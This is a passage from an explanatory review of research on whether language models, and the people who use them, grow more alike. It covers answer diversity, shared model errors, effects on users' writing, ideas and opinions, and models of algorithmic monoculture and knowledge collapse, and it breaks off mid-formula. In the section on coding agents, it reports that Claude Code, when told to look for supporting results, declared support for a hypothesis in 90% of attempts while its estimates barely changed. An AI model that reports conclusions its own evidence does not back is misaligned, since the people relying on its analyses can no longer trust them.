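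The rewards may also favour one answer when people have no clear preference. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and compared the ratings with scores from reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during tuning. The scores matched people's average ratings much less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because any two measures agree less when the clearly good and bad answers are excluded. But if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, tuning will push the system towards the higher-scoring ones.

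In the few models where outsiders can check, though, preference tuning was not where most of the narrowing happened. Parikh tested three open models after each stage of training and recorded how often they gave the census's most common answer:

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
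| After preference tuning | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The biggest jump in similarity comes with supervised fine-tuning. Some of that is the model learning to answer questions, since a base model asked to name a tree may write something else entirely. Other researchers have found a bigger role for preference tuning. For example, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that tuning with human feedback made a model's output less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did. They measured whole texts, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The companies behind the most popular chatbots don't publish the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders can't tell which stage matters most in them.

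Companies also make choices after training that affect variety. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they reply. Parikh could switch this off in 25 of them, and 22 of those gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Longer answers and the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models also agree when they have room to say more. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, and gave a sample of them to more than 70 models. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and reported that nearly all the replies compared time to either a river or a weaver.

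Long answers rarely match word for word, so the researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the questions. Different models' answers were often just as close. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight of the 25 models on average.

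Whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high depends on what you compare it with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different questions, which typically score about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that because they share a subject and style. When they paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

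Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. Even with a setting meant to make output more varied, 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be one if every model gave its own distinctive answers and about 22 if nobody could tell the models apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the description of two groups. They had a language model read each metaphor and record what it compared time to. In a set of 2,150 replies that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. Among 750 replies from newer models, the figures were 81% and 14%. The rest compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier, a candle and many other things. Time also turned out to be one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. (A revised version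 of the original paper, from October 2026, calls the weaver group secondary.)

This correction is fair but not very reassuring, because a set of answers in which nine in ten include the same metaphor is less varied than one split evenly between two. More seriously, neither team knows what people would have written. Comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus, and human volunteers might be nearly as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small online survey, but abandoned it because they suspected most of the replies came from chatbots.

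Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared people's and models' answers to standard creativity tests, and reported in 2025 that the models' answers were much more alike. This result and the one-word census make it likely that models give a narrower range of answers than people do to open questions. We don't yet know how much narrower the range is in ordinary use. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence has not established a hivemind, but they leave open whether there is one.

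### Do models make the same mistakes?

Shared errors among models matter more to a society's ability to correct its mistakes than similar metaphors do. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that two models had both got wrong, and measured how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer.

In one public set of exam results, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second public set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, and the figures were 60% and 33%.

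Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more of the same mistakes. Accuracy also mattered. On the four-option test, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two such models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are more often the same.

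Random guessing sets a low baseline for agreement, as do the unrelated questions in the hivemind study. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues do not report how often two students choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Some answers counted as errors may be correct. A 2024 check of the four-option test found faults in about 6.5% of its questions, including wrong answer keys. Where the key is wrong, the best models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong, which would make accurate models appear to make the same errors.

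The same doubt applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which selected 160 questions that all 37 of its models had got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. Where all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, the answer key itself may be wrong.

Faulty answer keys cannot explain everything, because Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task without an answer key. They had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models of average accuracy from different companies. By the formula for correlated guesses, 20 such models count as about 1.5 independent ones. That figure is probably too low, because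 a mistake in a human rating shifts all 20 models' apparent errors in the same direction. But even if the correlation were half as high, the models would count as fewer than three.

A majority vote is less able to correct errors when models make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, though the vote may have lost partly because it included some weak models. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is little evidence that the group knew the answers, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random on four-option questions would be right 98.7% of the time.

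Shared errors are a particular problem when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by marking the exam questions with a strong model's answers instead of the official key. Weaker models got higher marks than they deserved, because any mistake they shared with the strong model counted as correct. Marks were inflated most for models from the strong model's own company. Developers now also use models as raters in preference tuning, where a model can be rewarded for a mistake that the rater shares.

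## Do people who use AI systems become more alike?

Chatbots can give everybody similar answers without making everybody more alike, because people can ignore, edit or disagree with an answer. Researchers have therefore studied users' writing, ideas, opinions and choices as well as the models' answers.

| | Do users become more alike? | How good is the evidence? | Does the effect outlast use? |
|---|---|---|---|
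| Style | Yes, moderately | Fairly strong: experiments, plus weaker evidence from published texts | Unknown |
| Ideas | Usually, if AI supplies the ideas | Fairly strong: many experiments, with a small average effect | Perhaps, according to a few small studies |
| Opinions | They move towards a slanted assistant's view, which may or may not make them more alike | Good for the shift, poor for similarity | Perhaps for weeks, according to one second-hand report |
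| Actions | Possibly | Weak: mostly comparisons without random assignment | Unknown |

### Style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. About 778,000 of these were short stories on Reddit, local news articles on the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers scored how complex the writing in each text was, then tracked how widely the scores varied within each month from 2018 onwards.

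After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the spread narrowed in all three places. The abstracts were already growing more alike, but they began to do so nearly three times as fast.

This does not prove that ChatGPT was responsible. It became available almost everywhere at once, so there was no comparable group of writers without it. Sourati and colleagues instead checked whether changes in the share of AI-written texts predicted later changes in variety, and found that they did for the stories and the abstracts. But the test for the stories looked back as far as 20 months, and ChatGPT had been out for only 24 months when the data ended.

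Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, mentions a sharp drop in variety when ChatGPT arrived. Only the news articles show such a drop, and AI use did not predict changes in their variety, so something else may have changed at Patch.

An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The researchers had three language models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT, for example by rephrasing them or correcting the grammar, and compared the results with the originals. The spread in complexity fell significantly, by between about a fifth and a half, in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results. It rose by 23% in one, where Meta's Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

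Scimex also reports that style changed without a change in meaning. In the rewriting experiment behind that finding, 87% of the similarity scores between a rewritten text and its original were above 0.95, where 1 means identical. A model told to polish a text should preserve its meaning. The result does not show that people who start from a chatbot's draft end up with the ideas they would have had without it.

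Rewriting also made programs less accurate at predicting a writer's age, sex, politics or personality from a text. The programs more often misclassified writers as older, male or Democratic.

#### Indian and American writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had spent their whole lives in their own country. They randomly assigned 65 of them to see suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. Everyone wrote three short pieces, about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a short email asking for time off.

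The model supplied about half of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity rose by 0.26 standard deviations among the Indians and 0.33 among the Americans, so AI reduced the differences between the two groups' writing more than the differences within either group. The Vienna hospital discovered its mistake through a difference between clinics, so the loss of differences between groups deserves more attention than it usually gets.

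The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' more than the other way round. The model often suggested pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. One Indian who wrote without AI about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and honouring cows. Another, who used AI, wrote about sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

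Lost references to Indian culture cannot explain all of this. A program correctly identified whether the writer was Indian or American for 83% of the emails written without AI but only 60% of those written with it, although the emails were not about anything Indian or American. AI was not simply correcting the Indians' English either, since their grammatical errors did not fall significantly. The Indians did use a wider range of words with AI, reaching the American level, so their individual texts became more varied in vocabulary while this difference between the countries disappeared.

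These results are less certain than they look, because the significance tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as separate observations although only 118 people wrote them. The greater similarity is also unsurprising, since the same model wrote half of each AI-assisted text. But the AI users finished their texts 30 to 35% faster, so people outside the laboratory also have a good reason to accept suggestions.

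Neither study shows whether people's own writing style changes, because Agarwal and colleagues did not ask participants to write without AI afterwards and the rewriting experiment involved no new writing by people.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that language models make writing more varied in style while making its ideas more alike. They tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. If they are right, a measure of style could show an increase in variety even when the ideas had become less varied.

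### Ideas

In an early experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could get up to five. Readers thought the stories by people with access to AI were more original and better written, and the least creative writers gained the most. But these stories were roughly a tenth more similar to one another than the unaided ones. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

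The simplest explanation is that the model gave everybody much the same ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this by repeating the core of the experiment with ideas from a model playing a range of different characters. That change alone kept the stories varied as a group.

The largest review so far, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334, meaning that the AI users' work was about a third of a standard deviation more alike.

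An effect of 0.334 means that if you pick one piece of work by an AI user and one by somebody without AI at random, the AI user's piece will resemble the rest of its group more closely than the other piece resembles its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This assumes that the similarity scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found an effect of 0.863, which corresponds to 73%. But it included only six results on variety, and its margin of error ran from about 0.4 to 1.3. The newer, smaller estimate uses ten times as many results and is probably more accurate.

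The effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This pattern is more worrying than the reverse would be, because a society trying to correct a mistake usually has a defined problem to solve. A few studies in the review also compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and found a small fall in variety there too.

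#### Who supplies the idea?

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity*, separated two ways of using AI that other studies often mix. In a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis committed to in advance, they asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. One group had no AI, another received metaphors from a model, and the third thought up their own metaphors and used the model only to help explain them.

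The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher number means a less varied pool:

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplied metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped only with explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The pool of metaphors was significantly less varied when the model supplied metaphors, but not when it helped with the explanation. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This difference was no longer detectable when the model supplied metaphors, but the test of whether AI had narrowed the gap was not significant, so the apparent narrowing may be due to chance.

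But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, responses from people who had used AI only for the explanations also looked more alike than responses from people who had not used AI. This help made the wording more uniform but had little effect on the ideas, which agrees with the rewriting experiment on stories and abstracts.

Readers who did not know where the metaphors came from gave higher ratings to people who had taken ideas from AI. As in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, individual writers had most reason to choose the method that narrowed the group's range.

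People who took the model's ideas still kept a lot of their variety. Dong and Yakura had three models each simulate every participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the most varied of these simulated groups was much more uniform than the real people who had received metaphors from AI. So it would be a mistake to estimate how alike users are from how alike the models' answers are.

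#### Does the narrowing last?

De Rooij and Biskjaer found a few studies in which people did a new creative task after working with AI. The participants' answers to the new task also tended to be more alike. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

Qinghan Liu and colleagues ran a longer test in 2024 with 61 students. Those who used ChatGPT were more creative while they had it, but the advantage vanished when they no longer did. Their ideas remained more alike, even in a follow-up 30 days later. The study was too small to settle the matter.

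The cause of any such effect is also unclear. If people are reusing particular ideas they remember from the chatbot, the effect should fade, but it might not if they have learnt a way of approaching problems.

#### Experiments in which ideas became more varied

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with more than 800 people from over 40 countries. Participants saw example ideas, then thought of a new use for an everyday object. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, while others saw a few or many from ChatGPT. Each person's idea could become an example for later people in the same condition, so any effect of AI could build up.

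Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied and made that variety change faster from one round to the next, but seeing only a few had neither effect. Seeing many AI ideas did not make individual ideas more creative.

Two differences probably explain part of the contrast with Doshi and Hauser. Participants had to think of uses for everyday objects, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found less narrowing in open-ended tasks of this kind. The comparison group also saw other people's ideas, and people copy each other as well as machines. ChatGPT's examples may have introduced ideas that were not already circulating in the group. However, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the effect of seeing AI ideas, not of working with a chatbot, which is how most people now encounter them.

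Another way to avoid narrowing is to have the chatbot ask questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote down ideas and then revised them with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot asked them questions, their revised ideas were more varied as a group than their original ideas, and more varied than when the chatbot simply rewrote the ideas for them.

People may also undo some of the narrowing by editing what the AI writes. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a preregistered study, let people prompt the AI and edit its text freely, and varied whether they earned a reward for originality. Their editing restored much of the variety that complete AI drafts lacked. Experiments that only let people accept or reject suggestions may therefore exaggerate the narrowing, at least for people who care enough about the result to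 edit it.

Most studies, and the average across them, still show that people's ideas become somewhat more alike when they use AI. The contrary experiments show that this need not happen. The effect is strongest when people take their ideas from a model that gives everyone similar ones, which is probably also the easiest way to use it.

### Opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its position as people who wrote alone.

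In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were also significantly more likely to say they held the opinion its suggestions favoured, which suggests they hadn't accepted those suggestions just to finish sooner.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, users' views again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* lists the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions among the topics. It gives the shift as about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, but Particle.news is a news aggregator, so the number needs some caution.

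Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI writing suggestions shifted people's views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because users write the biased view themselves, and writing something can change what a person believes. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

#### A shift is not the same as becoming more alike

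Suppose four people answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and an assistant favours 5. If everybody moves up by half a point, their answers become 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The average has changed, but they disagree as much as before. If everybody instead moves a fifth of the way towards 5, their answers become 1.8, 2.6, 3.4 and 4.2. The average again rises by half a point, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 3 to 2.4.

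The average shift therefore doesn't show whether people became more alike. Digital Watch reports that people of all political leanings moved, which is compatible with either pattern. In the first experiment, some assistants praised social media while others attacked it, so their users could have ended up further apart.

People would become more alike only if the assistants they use leaned the same way. This is plausible because different companies' models tend to share default answers, but these experiments used deliberately slanted assistants, and an ordinary chatbot's slant is likely to be weaker. Even a shift that affected everyone equally would do harm, because it would give them a shared bias that averaging their views could not remove.

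It is uncertain how long the shift lasts. Liu Xia's article *AI与人* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, relays a report from *Nature* that the shift was still present in a survey several weeks later. Her brief description mentions both social media, the topic of the first experiment, and the death penalty, a topic of the second, so it is unclear which result lasted.

### What people choose to do

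There is much less evidence about what AI users do than about what they write. Some of the best comes from studies of recommender systems. The shoppers Lee and Hosanagar studied became more alike in what they bought, while Spotify's podcast listeners became less alike in what they listened to. For chatbots, most of the evidence is about researchers, who leave a public record of what they work on.

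Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* accepted for publication. They used a language model to find the roughly 311,000 papers that had used AI. One of the researchers, James Evans, also studied online journals and Wikipedia.

They used an embedding model, as the hivemind study did, to compare the range of topics covered by batches of AI papers and batches of other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

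Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. This may be partly because successful scientists were more likely to take up AI, though the difference remained among scientists with similar early careers. Hao and colleagues think the range of research topics narrowed because AI tools work best on topics that already have a lot of data. A scientist who wants to use these tools will therefore avoid questions with little data, even important ones.

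Hao and colleagues' comparison does not establish their further claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". They compared AI papers with other papers, but the claim requires comparing science with AI to science without it. A library that buys a shelf of books about trains covers no fewer subjects than before, even though the new shelf covers fewer than the average shelf. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and they would narrow science only if they replaced work on other topics by drawing away researchers or money.

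The AI papers may also look more alike partly because they describe similar methods. Most of the AI in this study was older software for finding patterns in data. Hao and colleagues found similar results for the most recent period, which includes language models, but they call that analysis preliminary.

Liu Xia mentions a study that concerns chatbots more directly. It covered more than 400,000 scientific papers and found that, since ChatGPT's release, authors had each published more papers, and the papers had become more alike in content and style. Its weakness, like that of the study of Reddit and Patch, is that many other things changed over the same years.

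#### More novel moves in Go

The most encouraging evidence about actions comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program that plays better than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021.

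After such programs arrived, players made better decisions. They also more often made moves that nobody in the records had made in the same position, and these new moves were better than new moves had been before. A system that everybody used seems to have helped people abandon old habits.

This lasted even when players were not using the tool. They may not consult a program during a professional game, so they were applying what they had learnt.

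Shin and colleagues, however, compared play with earlier play rather than comparing players with one another. Many professionals adopted the same new openings that the programs favoured, so play can become more novel while players become more alike. Go also differs from most social questions because a program can test its moves by playing millions of games against itself, each with a clear result. A language model that suggests a new housing policy has no comparable way to test it.

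#### Varied methods from coding agents

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that carry out a whole analysis themselves. They took the task from an earlier project, in which 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

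Alizadeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each attempt the task 20 times, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per attempt, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. By the researchers' measures, Codex's methods were about as varied as the humans', and Claude Code's were more varied.

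But some of the agents' choices were uniform. Codex used the same standard statistical technique in 95% of its attempts. Claude Code used varied methods, but its answers varied less than the human teams' did. Its estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero 77% of the time, compared with 59% for the human teams. Claude Code may have missed real effects, or some of the human teams may have found effects that were not there.

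The agents' conclusions were also easy to steer. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared support in 90% of its attempts, up from 10%, though its estimates hardly changed.

The agents worked alone, so the experiment shows what might happen if researchers handed over an entire analysis. It provides little evidence about researchers who use AI as an assistant. The agents also did not choose which question to study, and Hao and colleagues found the narrowing in that choice.

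## Would people becoming more alike leave errors uncorrected?

Sourati and colleagues think that people who became more alike by sharing a chatbot would notice their mistakes more slowly than before. They argue that groups of similar people are worse at solving problems and adapting to change.

Their data are about models and the people who use them, so for this claim about groups they rely on earlier work, and at one point they overstate what it found. They write that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the ablest individuals, but their source is Hong and Page's model, where that result follows largely from the assumptions. Among real teams, the average correlation between diversity and performance is close to zero.

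One of their smaller examples is more convincing. Differences in style rarely help anyone find a mistake, but people at risk of Alzheimer's disease often leave out words such as "the" and "is", repeat themselves and misspell things. If a chatbot removes these symptoms from everything they write, their doctors and families may miss an early warning.

Sourati and colleagues accept that people who differ a lot find it harder to coordinate. They also say that nobody has yet followed users for long enough to learn whether their reasoning changes, or whether such changes are reversible. So the link between lost variety and uncorrected mistakes rests mainly on theory.

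### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same system or practice. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop if all the plants are alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even if no such disaster happens.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

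Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Rankings contain random errors, and each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. (This is the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings.) The staff then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. On average, a firm's new employee is worth:

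| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 6.19, although they would have got 6.21 if neither had. When the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, both firms miss her, which happens 12.4% of the time. If the firms rely on their own staff, the second firm judges the candidates for itself, and both miss her only 11.6% of the time. The two firms together do best when just one of them uses the algorithm.

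Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey slower. They prove that it can happen if the second firm does better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and also does better when its competitor is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model. With another common kind of random error, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

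The losses in the worked examples are also small. In one, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total. In another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much larger if a bad employee costs a firm more than she produces, because the total can then go from positive to negative.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, when no candidate has a negative value, firms choosing selfishly always get at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and algorithms there are. They call this "rather reassuring", though half is a lot to lose. The result is an upper limit on the loss, not an estimate of it.

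Their proof also assumes, roughly, that every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far sources of advice can depart from this assumption, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The assumption may fail in a society that needs to correct a mistake, as it did in Vienna in 1846, because most of the society's advice on the question is wrong.

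These models describe one round of hiring, so nobody learns from the results. In practice, an employer finds out how good its own employees are, but not how good the people it rejected would have been. If all employers wrongly reject the same kind of applicant, none of them collects the evidence that would show the mistake. Zollman's doctors are in a similar position when they all stop using the better drug.

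### People whom every system rejects

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in a thousand is rejected by all three. If they use the same algorithm and so make the same mistakes, one in ten is. Each employer is as accurate as before, but a hundred times as many good applicants are rejected by all three.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measured it as the ratio of how often every system fails the same person to how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. In the example, the ratio is 100. In tests on standard datasets, systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups such as a race or sex, so an audit that compared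 only group averages could miss much of it.

The results were mixed for systems built from the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. The overlap in their failures depended on how developers adapted the model. Two employers whose software comes from the same foundation model may therefore still make different mistakes.

A person whom every employer rejects may know that the system is wrong, but she cannot prove it. If one employer with different methods had hired her, her work would have been evidence of the mistake.

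### Will people stop adding to what everybody knows?

Firms in these models choose among candidates but don't affect which candidates exist. Knowledge is different, because people have to produce it and pass it on.

In "AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse" (2024), Andrew Peterson modelled a community whose members can learn in the traditional way or get cheaper knowledge from an AI system. The AI gives them mostly common ideas and leaves out rare ones. As more people choose the AI, public knowledge narrows towards the common ideas. In his default version of the model, making AI knowledge 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

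That number comes from a model, and we can infer little from it about any real community. Peterson also points out that people, unlike language models, can choose what to learn from. If they realise that rare knowledge is valuable, they will put more effort into finding it, which limits the damage. How much it does so depends largely on whether people know what they are missing. A doctor who has never heard of an unusual explanation is unlikely to make the extra effort to find it.

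Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same phrase for a different process. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everybody can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. For example, an investor needs to know what a bond is and how much risk she can bear. She learns about both when she studies, and a little of what she learns adds to the community's stock of general knowledge. She has no reason to consider this benefit to others when she decides how hard to study.

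Then an AI agent starts giving her good advice about her own situation. She sensibly studies less, and her decisions are no worse. But if everybody does this, the community adds less to its general knowledge. People also get more out of studying when they have more general knowledge to build on, so as that knowledge shrinks, they study even less. If people cut back sharply enough when studying is less useful, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains excellent. Making the AI more accurate helps up to a point and then does harm.

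Acemoglu and colleagues cite some evidence that the first part of this is happening. Programmers used to post questions on the website Stack Overflow, where thousands of others could read the answers. Activity there has fallen as people have turned to chatbots, which answer in private. Wikipedia has also lost readers and contributions on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

The collapse is only a theoretical possibility, in a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the second objection in an extension where AI adds some knowledge of its own. General knowledge then falls to a low level but not to zero, as long as what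 AI produces is not a perfect substitute for human effort.

People in this model do not become more alike, although the theory is sometimes cited as a warning about homogenisation. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that they all have the same preferences from the start, and that each generation is gone before the next one arrives. They lose knowledge because they study less. Studying less could still make a society worse at correcting mistakes, since somebody has to gather the evidence, but encouraging people to think differently would help only if it also made them study more.

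*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a similar social dilemma. Each person gains by using AI, but the AI gets worse as developers train new versions on text that older versions wrote. The harm depends on how strong people's reasons are for doing the work themselves and on how much the AI deteriorates. The deterioration may be mild as long as developers keep their original human text.

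#### One adviser for everyone

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model by two of the same economists that deals more directly with monoculture. In the model, people repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI system learns from everybody's beliefs, combines them into one signal and feeds it back. The question is whether this brings the beliefs people eventually agree on closer to the truth.

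The answer depends partly on how fast the AI updates and on whether there is one system or many. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data improve learning in a wide range of conditions. If it updates too quickly, no weighting does this. Local systems, each trained on people who are close together or on a single topic, improve learning in every environment considered. Replacing them with one global system worsens learning about at least one of the things people are trying to find out.

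This supports the worry about everyone using the same chatbot better than the theories of knowledge collapse do. But it does not show that learning gets worse overall, because a global system might do better on everything else.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In an information cascade, people stop using their own evidence because they copy each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group that keeps gathering and using evidence but can still become unable to learn.

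Suppose 100 people want to know how many hours a medicine lasts. In every round, each person takes a measurement and tells a chatbot her overall estimate and how sure she is of it. The chatbot combines everybody's estimates and reports the result to all 100 people. Each person then combines that result with her own measurements, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain.

Nobody keeps track of where the information came from. If Ann measures eight hours and tells the chatbot, its next answer will be slightly closer to eight. She treats that answer as independent support for her measurement, becomes more confident, and tells the chatbot so. The chatbot then treats her report as new evidence, although part of it comes from the chatbot's own earlier answer. Developers make the same mistake if they train a chatbot on people's preferences without allowing for its influence on those preferences.

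Whether this gets out of hand depends on three numbers. N is the number of users plus the chatbot, so N − 1 is the number of users. λ₁ is how much the chatbot trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the chatbot. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a trust of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of what they claim. The threshold is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

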